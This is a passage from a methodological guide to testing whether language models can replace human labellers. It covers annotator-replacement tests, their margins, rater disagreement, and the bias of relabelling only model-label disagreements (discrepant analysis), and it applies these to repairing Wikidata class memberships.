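Yet the model was less close to the others than Ida and Jon were, and only level with Kay. It also matched the majority on only 78 boats, compared with 84 for Kay, 90 for Ida and 96 for Jon. The model passes because of the margin, and with ε = 0 it would not have beaten any of them.

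The margin also affected the results of the real tests, in which Calderon and colleagues varied it for four models. The models failed on nearly every dataset when the margin was below 0.05 and passed on nearly every one when it was above 0.3. A researcher who chose the margin after seeing the results could often get either answer, so it should be fixed in advance. The suggested margins are most lenient towards the model when the labellers are experts, because expert labels cost the most. This makes sense for saving money, but less sense when mistakes have serious consequences.

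In the main experiment, six models from 2024 labelled ten datasets without examples in the prompt. They passed in 25 of the 56 combinations of model and dataset. No model passed on the dataset that involved comparing chatbot conversations or the one that involved rating summaries. Putting four examples in the prompt let two models pass on the summaries. Asking for step-by-step reasoning lowered performance in 45 per cent of cases.

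How often a model agreed with the majority did not reliably predict whether it passed. Gemini 1.5 Pro passed on sorting word associations into sixteen types, although it matched the majority only 39 per cent of the time, while GPT-4o failed on the chatbot conversations with a 68 per cent match. Pairs of human labellers agreed on 66 per cent of the conversations but only 33 per cent of the word associations, so Gemini's 39 per cent was a respectable score on the word associations.

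The basic test can pass a model that never finds a member of a rare concept. Suppose 5 of 100 items are members, all three people label every item correctly, and the model answers "negative" every time. Each person is closer on 5 items and the model on none, so the difference is 0.05. That is well inside the margin, so the model passes against all three people. Calderon and colleagues acknowledge the problem and offer a version that gives more weight to items with rare labels. Anyone testing a rare concept should use that version and also report sensitivity.

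### When different people labelled different items

The alternative annotator test compares the model with individual annotators, so each of them has to label a good number of items. Many datasets don't allow this comparison. A crowd worker may label only three items, and some datasets don't record who gave which label.

*ALTRA-TEST* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) gets around this by testing whether agreement falls when the model's label replaces a human one. All three people who wrote the earlier test also worked on this one. Every item needs at least three human labels, but it doesn't matter whose they are. The program draws three labels for each item and measures agreement across the whole sample with Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic related to kappa that allows for several labellers. It then replaces one of the three labels with the model's and measures agreement again.

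For example, suppose the three labels drawn for a boat are "positive", "negative" and "positive". If the model answers "positive" and its answer replaces the "negative", all three labels agree. If the model answers "negative" and its answer replaces one of the positives, the labels are still split two to one.

The program repeats this hundreds of times, each time resampling the items with replacement. If *R*ₕ is the agreement among people and *R*ₘ the agreement after the replacement, each round gives

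*R*ₘ − *R*ₕ + 0.1 × (1 − *R*ₕ)

The model passes if the fifth percentile of these values is above zero. The last term is the margin, which allows disagreement to grow by up to 10%. If human agreement is 0.70, disagreement is 0.30 and the margin is 0.03, so agreement with the model included must reliably stay above 0.67.

Omar and colleagues checked the test in simulations where they knew the right answers. With four possible labels and 100 items, it passed 88 per cent of the models that were more accurate than the people, and fewer than 5 per cent of those that were less accurate. They conclude that about 100 items are often enough. With two labels, however, the test passed only 82 per cent of the more accurate models even with 200 items, so a user who is testing yes/no verdicts should plan for more than 100.

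They then tried 18 models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. With step-by-step prompts, the models passed in 71 of 201 combinations, or 35 per cent. Counting each model's best prompt raised this to 47 per cent, but choosing the prompt on the same items overstates how well the models do. The task mattered more than the model. Every text model passed on star ratings for restaurant reviews, but none passed on judging how persuasive an argument is.

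One set of images came with known correct labels, so the researchers could check whether passing the test went with accuracy. Eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as the average person passed, and none of the 36 less accurate combinations did. This is good evidence that the test works where the categories are clear, as they were for these images.

### What a pass proves

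A model that passes either test is about as good as one typical labeller, within the margin. It may still be worse than the procedure it replaces. If three people are each right 80 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, their majority is right 90 per cent of the time. A model that is right 80 per cent of the time could pass as a substitute for any one of them, but it would be less accurate than their majority. Running it three times would add little, because its repeated votes are strongly correlated.

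Passing the test means even less when people hardly agree. In simulations by Omar and colleagues, a model that gave random labels never passed when human agreement was above 0.1. When agreement was below 0.05, the random model passed 62 to 92 per cent of the time, because the human labels were almost random too. Omar and colleagues recommend using the test only when agreement is at least 0.2.

A model can also pass by matching the labels of the largest group of labellers. Omar and colleagues simulated two groups with different views. Models that followed the larger group often passed. When that group dominated, models that followed the smaller group rarely passed, even if they made fewer errors by the smaller group's standard.

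A model can pass the test on pooled ratings and still fail it within some groups of raters, as happened with DICES-350, a set of conversations that 123 people rated for safety. Four models passed when the test used everyone's ratings. When it was run separately in 13 groups defined by age, education, gender and race, only Gemma-3-12B passed in all of them. The other three failed among Latinx raters, and one of them also failed in two other groups. The failures were narrow, and running 13 tests on each model makes a chance failure more likely, so this is weak evidence that the models misjudge what Latinx raters think.

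Neither test can detect a mistake that the model shares with the labellers. Hampton describes an earlier experiment about an animal that was born to two zebras but, after a special diet, looked and behaved just like a horse. Only a third of the participants said it was really a zebra, though a biologist who classifies animals by parentage would call it one. A model that agreed with most of the participants would do well on either test but be wrong by the biologist's definition.

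Calderon and colleagues offer a variant for cases where an expert can label some of the items. It compares how well the model and non-experts each match the expert. This is the better test when the definition is technical, but the result still depends on who the non-experts are, because almost any model will look good beside people who don't understand the task.

### Keeping the disagreement in the data

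A reference set can store the share of people who answered "positive" for each item, instead of a single label. The model predicts that share, and its score is the average distance between its predictions and the recorded shares. Suppose 55 of 100 people call a boat a sailing boat. A model that predicts 50 per cent is off by 5 points. One that predicts 100 per cent is off by 45, though it would get full marks if the reference set stored only the majority label.

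The simplest way to get a prediction is to ask the model what share of people would say yes. Running an ordinary prompt many times and counting the positive verdicts measures how consistent the model is rather than how much people agree. By that count, a model that always gives the same answer would appear to predict that everyone agrees.

Measuring the share of people who say an item falls under a concept takes many raters. If the population is evenly split and only five people rate an item, a correct prediction of 50 per cent will still differ from the recorded share by 19 points on average. With 100 raters, the average difference is 4 points. Some existing datasets, including DICES-350, have about that many ratings per item, but for a new concept, collecting that many may only be affordable for a small set of borderline items.

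Omar and colleagues leave a test based on whole distributions for future work. For now, they offer a stricter version of their own test, which also fails a model that raises agreement too much, since it may obscure real differences between people. The stricter version needs far more data. In simulations, a model exactly as accurate as the people passed only 36 per cent of the time with 200 items and 52 per cent with 300.

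If half the raters say that an item falls under a concept and half say it doesn't, they may all be sure of their answers or all be undecided. Asking some raters the same question again after a few weeks helps to distinguish these cases, because undecided people will often change their answers. Recording which rater gave which answer also lets the user look for groups that apply the concept differently.

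Raters can also mark every answer they find acceptable, which helps when more than one rating is reasonable. Luke Guerdan and colleagues call such items indeterminate in their 2025 paper *Validating LLM-as-a-judge systems under rating indeterminacy*. The table shows how two very different boats could get identical results when raters have to choose one answer.

| What 100 raters think | If they must choose one answer | If they may mark both |
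|---|---|---|
| 60 are sure it is a sailing boat and 40 are sure it isn't | 60 positive, 40 negative | 60 accept "positive", 40 accept "negative" |
| All of them find both answers reasonable, and 60 lean towards "positive" | 60 positive, 40 negative | 100 accept "positive", 100 accept "negative" |

The user could then count a verdict as correct if at least half of the raters accept it. Only "positive" would be correct for the first boat, but either answer would be correct for the second. If the user scored against the majority label instead, "negative" would count as an error for the second boat. Raters, like the model, also need a separate "cannot tell" option for descriptions that omit a relevant fact.

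This way of scoring is lenient, because the model can't be marked wrong on an item where both answers are acceptable. The user should report how many items are like this and score the rest separately. An organisation that must give one answer in every case, such as a platform removing posts, can use the items with two acceptable answers to find the clauses in its rule that need to be more precise.

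## Working through disagreements between model and reference

Scoring a model against reference labels treats every disagreement as the model's error, even when the label is wrong. Someone has to read the cases to tell whether the model or the label is wrong.

### The 213 disagreements of 2024

Allen and Groth ran their classifier in the last week of February 2024, testing seven models on 39 classes they had sampled from Wikidata and CaLiGraph. The runs cost about $225.

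| Model | Wikidata: accuracy | Wikidata: kappa | CaLiGraph: accuracy | CaLiGraph: kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 83.0% | 0.660 | 90.0% | 0.788 |
| Gemma 7B | 72.6% | 0.454 | 78.3% | 0.547 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 69.7% | 0.393 | 89.3% | 0.767 |
| Gemma 2B | 67.4% | 0.330 | 56.3% | 0.090 |
| Mistral 7B | 67.1% | 0.342 | 81.2% | 0.605 |
| Llama 2 70B | 63.1% | 0.239 | 63.7% | 0.252 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 62.7% | 0.255 | 84.2% | 0.665 |

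All seven models are long out of date, so these figures are only of historical interest, but the analysis of the errors has remained more useful. One of the two researchers read all 213 cases in which GPT-4 disagreed with a graph, judged each from the description, and assigned it a cause.

| Cause | Wikidata | CaLiGraph | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description lacked the necessary data | 34 (25.0%) | 28 (36.4%) | 62 (29.1%) |
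| Graph omitted a true membership | 15 (11.0%) | 19 (24.7%) | 34 (16.0%) |
| Graph asserted a false membership | 33 (24.3%) | 20 (26.0%) | 53 (24.9%) |
| Model reasoned wrongly | 54 (39.7%) | 10 (13.0%) | 64 (30.0%) |
| Total | 136 | 77 | 213 |

The reviewer attributed 87 of the 213 disagreements (41 per cent) to the graphs. Faulty reasoning was the most common cause on Wikidata and the least common on CaLiGraph, perhaps because CaLiGraph's narrow classes leave a model little to interpret.

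(The paper's abstract gives GPT-4's F1 scores as 0.830 and 0.893, but the results table has 0.823 and 0.889 in its F1 column, and the abstract's figures match the column for the area under the curve. The counts of errors, 140 false negatives and 73 false positives, appear to follow the usual convention, even though the paper's pseudo-code swaps the two names. A false membership in the graph and a description with too little data should both lead to a rejected "member", and on CaLiGraph those two causes account for 48 cases, close to the 50 listed as false negatives.)

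Newer models have done well on related tasks. In *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026*, Philippov, Salman and colleagues (2026) had models choose which of a word's dictionary senses fits a sentence. The best model chose correctly 95.6 per cent of the time, once lexicographers had corrected some of the reference labels. In *Conceptual Diagnostics for Knowledge Graphs and Large Language Models*, Uceda-Sosa and colleagues asked eleven models yes/no questions about Wikidata's class hierarchy, such as whether one occupation is a type of another. Most of the models were released after Allen and Groth's tests, and about 90 per cent of the answers were consistent and correct. Neither study had models judge whether an entity fits a single definition, so these results are only indirect evidence of how current models would do on Allen and Groth's classes.

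### Sorting disagreements by cause

Allen and Groth's categories don't include badly written definitions or words that the model and the database use differently. They probably classified such cases as errors in the model's reasoning, a category that includes misinterpreting the definition. Separating these cases gives five causes of disagreement: too little information, a wrong label, wrong reasoning, a faulty definition, and a word used differently.

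To sort a case, the reviewer first reads the definition and the description, without the label, the verdict or the rationale, and writes down "member", "non-member" or "cannot tell". The reviewer then opens the rationale and works through these questions in order:

1. Does the description contain every fact needed to apply the definition? If not, the cause is too little information. The reviewer should find the missing fact, add it and run the case again, because another cause may be hiding behind this one.
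2. Does the answer depend on which of two ordinary meanings a word has? If so, the cause is a different understanding of that word.
3. Does the definition, read plainly, give an answer that its authors would reject? If so, the definition is at fault.
4. Does the reviewer's answer match the label or the verdict? It can match only one of them, since they contradict each other. If it matches the verdict, the label is wrong, and if it matches the label, the model reasoned wrongly.

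Suppose the definition of a sailing boat is "a boat propelled mainly by sail". Here is an invented case of each kind:

- *Too little information.* The catalogue lists a yacht as a sailing boat. Its description mentions two masts and an engine but not which of them does most of the work, so the model answers "negative". The builder's brochure explains that the engine is for use in harbours. Once the user adds that sentence, the model answers "positive".
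- *Wrong label.* The catalogue lists a ferry as a sailing boat, but its description mentions two diesel engines and no sails. The model answers "negative" and is right. An editor had linked the ferry to the wrong class.
- *Wrong reasoning.* A ketch "crosses oceans under sail and uses its diesel to enter port". The model answers "negative" on the grounds that a boat with a diesel engine is a motorboat. The description settles the matter, and the model has ignored the word "mainly".
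- *A fault in the definition.* A racing yacht has stood in a museum hall since 1950. Nothing propels it, so the model answers "negative", which follows from the text. But the authors never meant a sailing boat to stop being one when it retires. "Designed to be propelled mainly by sail" would fix this.
- *A different understanding of a word.* The catalogue lists a large three-masted clipper as a sailing boat. The model accepts that it sails, but answers "negative" because a vessel of that size is a ship and not a boat. The catalogue's editors use "boat" for vessels of any size. Nobody disagrees about the clipper itself.

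In all five cases the model's verdict is "negative" and the catalogue's label is "member", so the cases look the same in the table of results, but they need different remedies.

| Cause | What to change |
|---|---|
| Too little information | The description |
| Wrong label | The label, and the database it came from |
| Wrong reasoning | The prompt or the model |
| Fault in the definition | The definition, and then every label that depends on the changed clause |
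| Different understanding of a word | The definition, by stating what the word means, or the database, if its class has a misleading name |

The wrong fix can create new problems. If the user relabels the clipper to match the model's verdict, the reference set will use "boat" in one sense for the clipper and in another for every other large vessel. If the user responds to the poorly described yacht by telling the model to be more lenient, the model may start accepting motorboats with equally poor descriptions.

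### Disagreements about meaning

Two people can agree on every fact about tomatoes and still disagree about whether to call a tomato a fruit or a vegetable. Philosophers call this dispute over words a *metalinguistic disagreement*, as distinct from a factual one, such as whether a tomato is healthier than an apple. In *A Benchmark for the Detection of Metalinguistic Disagreements*, Allen and Groth (2025) tried to find out how often language models and Wikidata have metalinguistic disagreements.

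The study used 250 Wikidata statements from T-REx, a dataset that pairs such statements with the opening text of Wikipedia articles. Nine models, run in July 2024, each received a statement with its text, wrote a rationale and judged whether the statement was true. GPT-4o then judged whether each rationale showed a disagreement about meaning.

The nine models each rejected between 10 and 50 per cent of the statements. By GPT-4o's count, disagreements about meaning occurred in 4 per cent of the statements for the best model, GPT-4o itself, and in 26 per cent for the worst, Mistral 7B. Across all models, these disagreements made up about 40 per cent of the rejections (219 of 554).

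Allen and Groth acknowledge that no person checked these judgements, and that GPT-4o may have mistaken ordinary errors for disagreements about meaning. Their two examples, both from Claude 3 Haiku, show how hard it is to tell the two apart. In one, Wikidata records that chocolate is made from sugar. The model rejected this because sugar is not a "primary ingredient", which is plausibly a narrower reading of "made from" than Wikidata's. In the other, Wikidata records that James II of England was followed by Mary II. The model rejected this on the grounds that Mary had "replaced" James and so had not immediately followed him. This could be an unusual understanding of "followed by", but it looks more like a bad inference, since being replaced by someone is one way of being followed by them.

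The rates also rise with the models' overall error rates. Mistral 7B rejected the most statements and had the most supposed disagreements about meaning. A weak model is more likely to make mistakes than to apply its own consistent meaning of "followed by", so the 26 per cent figure is probably too high.

To test whether a disagreement comes from the meaning of a phrase or from bad reasoning, the user can add a sentence that defines the disputed phrase, such as "'Followed by' means that the second person was the next to hold the office", and run the case again. If the model now accepts the statement, the disagreement was probably about meaning. If it still rejects it, the model is probably reasoning badly. Repeating the original prompt a few times also helps, because some verdicts change by chance.

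Allen and Groth conclude that correcting the database, or showing the model the right facts, resolves a factual disagreement, while a disagreement about meaning needs a clearer definition in the prompt or a better-designed relation in the database. This holds even if their rates are off. An editor who treated the chocolate case as a factual disagreement might delete "sugar" from Wikidata and so remove a true statement.

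### Why relabelling only the disagreements inflates accuracy

Allen and Groth's error analysis has two weaknesses as a measurement. One person did all the judging, and that person read only the disagreements.

Disputed cases are hard to judge, so a second reader might well have sorted many of the 213 differently. In *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (Nahum, Calderon and colleagues, 2024), two experts judged whether a text was consistent with its source, mostly in cases where models had contradicted the original label. The experts agreed only 76 per cent of the time at first, and 93 per cent after discussing their differences.

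Reading only the disagreements is the more serious weakness if someone uses the results to revise the score. GPT-4 matched about 664 of 800 Wikidata labels, or 83 per cent. The reviewer found that Wikidata was wrong in 48 of the other 136 cases. Correcting those 48 labels would raise GPT-4's score to 712, or 89 per cent, but that score may be too high because nobody checked the 664 agreements. Where GPT-4 and Wikidata made the same mistake, the revised score still counts GPT-4's answer as correct.

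Medical statisticians call this procedure *discrepant analysis* or *discrepant resolution*. A laboratory compares a new test with an older, imperfect one, then uses a better test only on the patients whose two results disagree. The FDA's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) includes a worked example with 220 patients.

The new test and the old one agreed on 211 patients and disagreed on nine. A definitive test showed that the new test was right about eight of the nine. Correcting the old test's results for those eight raised the new test's apparent agreement from 95.9 to 99.5 per cent. But applying the definitive test to all 220 patients showed that both tests had been wrong about seven of the patients they agreed on, missing six who had the condition and flagging one who didn't.

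| | Compared with the old test | After correcting disagreements only | Compared with the definitive test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 211/220 (95.9%) | 219/220 (99.5%) | 212/220 (96.4%) |
| Sensitivity | 40/44 (90.9%) | 45/46 (97.8%) | 44/51 (86.3%) |
| Specificity | 171/176 (97.2%) | 174/174 (100%) | 168/169 (99.4%) |

The correction made the estimate of sensitivity worse. It had been about 5 points too high and became more than 11 points too high.

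If the definitive test is never wrong, the size of the error in accuracy is easy to state:

accuracy after correcting disagreements − true accuracy = share of items on which both sources are wrong

Here that share is 7/220, or 3.2 per cent. The FDA also notes that the corrected agreement can never be lower than the original, because the procedure can turn disagreements into agreements but not the reverse. Even settling the nine disagreements by tossing a coin would raise agreement from 95.9 to about 98 per cent on average.

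*Quantifying the bias associated with use of discrepant analysis* finds that the bias is usually upward, and *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, a systematic review, reports that statisticians typically advise against discrepant analysis. A laboratory can still retest disputed samples to learn more about them. In the study described in *Clinical Performance of a Fully Integrated Sample-to-Answer Multiplex PCR Respiratory Panel*, a laboratory blind to the earlier results retested the disputed samples. The study reported the retest results separately and left the main agreement figures unchanged.

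Studies of language models often change the figures after reviewing disagreements. Nahum and colleagues replaced the original labels with the experts' judgements where the two conflicted and kept every label that the models had agreed with. GPT-4's accuracy rose from 73 to 83 per cent. Much of the gain is probably real, since the experts saw neither the original labels nor the models' answers, and GPT-4o, which was not used to choose the cases, gained almost as much. But 83 per cent is likely to be too high. Nahum and colleagues note that a model that had memorised a dataset would tend to repeat the dataset's errors, making them harder to find. This would also inflate the revised score, because each repeated error would count as correct.

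Philippov and colleagues are more careful about what their corrections show. From 4,917 labelled words, they flagged 363 on which at least six of eight versions of GPT-5.5 disagreed with the label, and left the other 4,554 labels unchecked. Three lexicographers independently reviewed each flagged word. When at least two chose the same sense, the researchers used it as the label, which changed 211 labels. They removed another 56 words because the lexicographers could not answer or agree. They warn that every correction moved a label towards a sense that at least one leading model had preferred. The 211 changes could raise a model's score by up to 4.3 points, which is a lot when the best models are less than a point apart. For the same reason, they do not estimate how many labels in the whole set are wrong.

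*A comprehensive study of LLM-based argument classification* (2025) discusses raising GPT-4o's accuracy to 91 per cent to allow for the annotators' mistakes, but calls this premature because nobody had checked the cases where the model and the annotators agreed. It suggests that mistakes are probably very rare in those cases because they are easier. Mistakes may well be rarer there, but agreements usually far outnumber disagreements. In the FDA's example, only 3 per cent of the agreements were wrong, but these hid seven of the new test's eight errors.

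### A blind review that includes agreements

Reviewers who know that they are reading only disputed cases know that either the label or the model's verdict must be wrong, and they may start looking for mistakes in the label. The remedy is to shuffle the disagreements together with a random sample of agreements. At least two reviewers then judge every case without seeing the label, the verdict or which group the case came from.

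The user then scales up the results from the sampled agreements to all the agreements. The table shows this calculation for GPT-4's roughly 800 verdicts on Wikidata, assuming that the reviewer was right about the 48 wrong labels found among the disagreements and using a hypothetical review of 100 of the 664 agreements.

| Agreements found wrong, of 100 | Estimated number wrong, of 664 | Estimated accuracy |
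|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 89.0% |
| 3 | 20 | 86.5% |
| 7 | 46 | 83.2% |

If 7 per cent of the agreements were wrong, GPT-4's true accuracy would be almost exactly the 83 per cent that it scored against the uncorrected labels. With three found wrong in a sample of 100, the 95 per cent interval for accuracy is also wide, from about 82 to 88 per cent. The user should therefore publish the original table along with the corrected estimate.

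It is best to sample positive and negative agreements separately. In the FDA's example, six of the seven shared mistakes were patients whom both tests had missed, and these mistakes affect only sensitivity. When members are rare, the missed ones are scattered among very many negative agreements, so the sample of negative agreements has to be large.

Hiding a model's answers from reviewers is not enough if those answers also influenced which items were sampled. *WhoSaidIt* (2026) deliberately included many texts on which Claude 3.7 Sonnet had disagreed with the original labels, and later tested Claude on the same texts. The main annotators did not see Claude's answers, but the paper still warns readers to treat its scores with caution. Scores on such a sample measure performance on disputed cases and shouldn't be used to estimate accuracy on ordinary ones.

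### Repairing the database

Disagreements are useful for finding errors, though they are a poor basis for measuring accuracy. Of the 213 cases that GPT-4 flagged for Allen and Groth, 41 per cent were faults in the graphs. Those faults made up about 6 per cent of the roughly 1,550 labels. Checking only the flagged cases was therefore up to seven times as efficient as reading every label, depending on how many faults remained among the cases where GPT-4 agreed with the graphs.

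A model's confidence can help reviewers decide which disagreements to check first. Nahum and colleagues combined four models and several prompts into one confidence score. When that score was above 95 per cent for an answer that contradicted the label, the label was wrong over two-thirds of the time.

An editor also needs a source before changing a public database, and a model's verdict does not count as one. In *Traceable LLM-based validation of statements in knowledge graphs*, Adam and Kliegr (2024) have the model look for evidence in documents instead of relying on its memory. Their program finds Wikidata statements that lack a required reference, searches the web and splits the results into paragraphs. The model then judges whether each paragraph directly proves the statement, only suggests it or does not support it, and only direct proof counts. For the statement that Václav Havel received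 the Gottlieb Duttweiler Prize, the program found two supporting pages in about 15 seconds.

Adam and Kliegr demonstrated the method on Wikidata but measured its accuracy on a separate set of 3,438 statements about biology and medicine, half true and half made false by swapping in another entity. Llama 3 70B confirmed 44 per cent of the true statements and 6 per cent of the false ones, so 88 per cent of its confirmations were correct.

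With these error rates, the method is much better at finding references than at finding mistakes. Suppose 99 per cent of a database's statements are true. Nearly all of the confirmed statements would then be true, but so would about 98 per cent of the unconfirmed ones, because the method fails to confirm more than half of the true statements. An editor who deleted every unconfirmed statement would therefore remove more than half of the database's true statements.

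People also have to check the model's confirmations. In one demonstration, GPT-4 judged that a paragraph supported the statement that bioluminescence is different from phosphorescence, although it wrote in its explanation that the paragraph did not mention phosphorescence. The statement is true, but the paragraph would be useless as a reference for it. GPT-4 had relied on its training, which the method is meant to prevent.

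Uceda-Sosa and colleagues look for whole regions of a database that need attention. They asked models about each link in eight Wikidata hierarchies in several equivalent ways, such as "Is A a type of B?" and "Is every kind of A also a B?". Mixed answers from a model probably indicate a problem with the model, but a link that several models consistently contradict is worth checking. Mixed answers occurred for about 10 per cent of the groups of questions and consistent contradictions for about 2 per cent. In about 85 per cent of the contradictions, the models rejected a link that Wikidata contains, so the method mostly flags existing links and seldom suggests missing ones.

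Music genres stood out among the disagreements. The 100 most disputed links accounted for nearly half of the total, many of them around English folk and country music. Some people use "country music" as another name for folk music, while some Wikidata contributors use it for a specific North American genre. The contributors would have to agree on what the class means and write that in its description, because deleting links would not settle the difference.

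An automated repair needs to be checked by something other than the model that made it. Peng and colleagues used the model Mixtral 8x7B to cut and merge links in Wikidata's hierarchy. Together with rules for removing empty and rare classes, this reduced the hierarchy from 4.1 million classes to about 17,000. They then had Mixtral judge whether entities belonged to their classes in the old and new versions, and its judgments favored the new one. Some of the improvement is surely real, since the old hierarchy classified cities as mathematical objects. But if Mixtral is wrong about what a class means, it may cut a correct link and then judge the result to be correct. In a fairer test, people would judge a random sample of memberships from both versions without knowing which version each came from. They would also count the correct memberships that the repair had removed.
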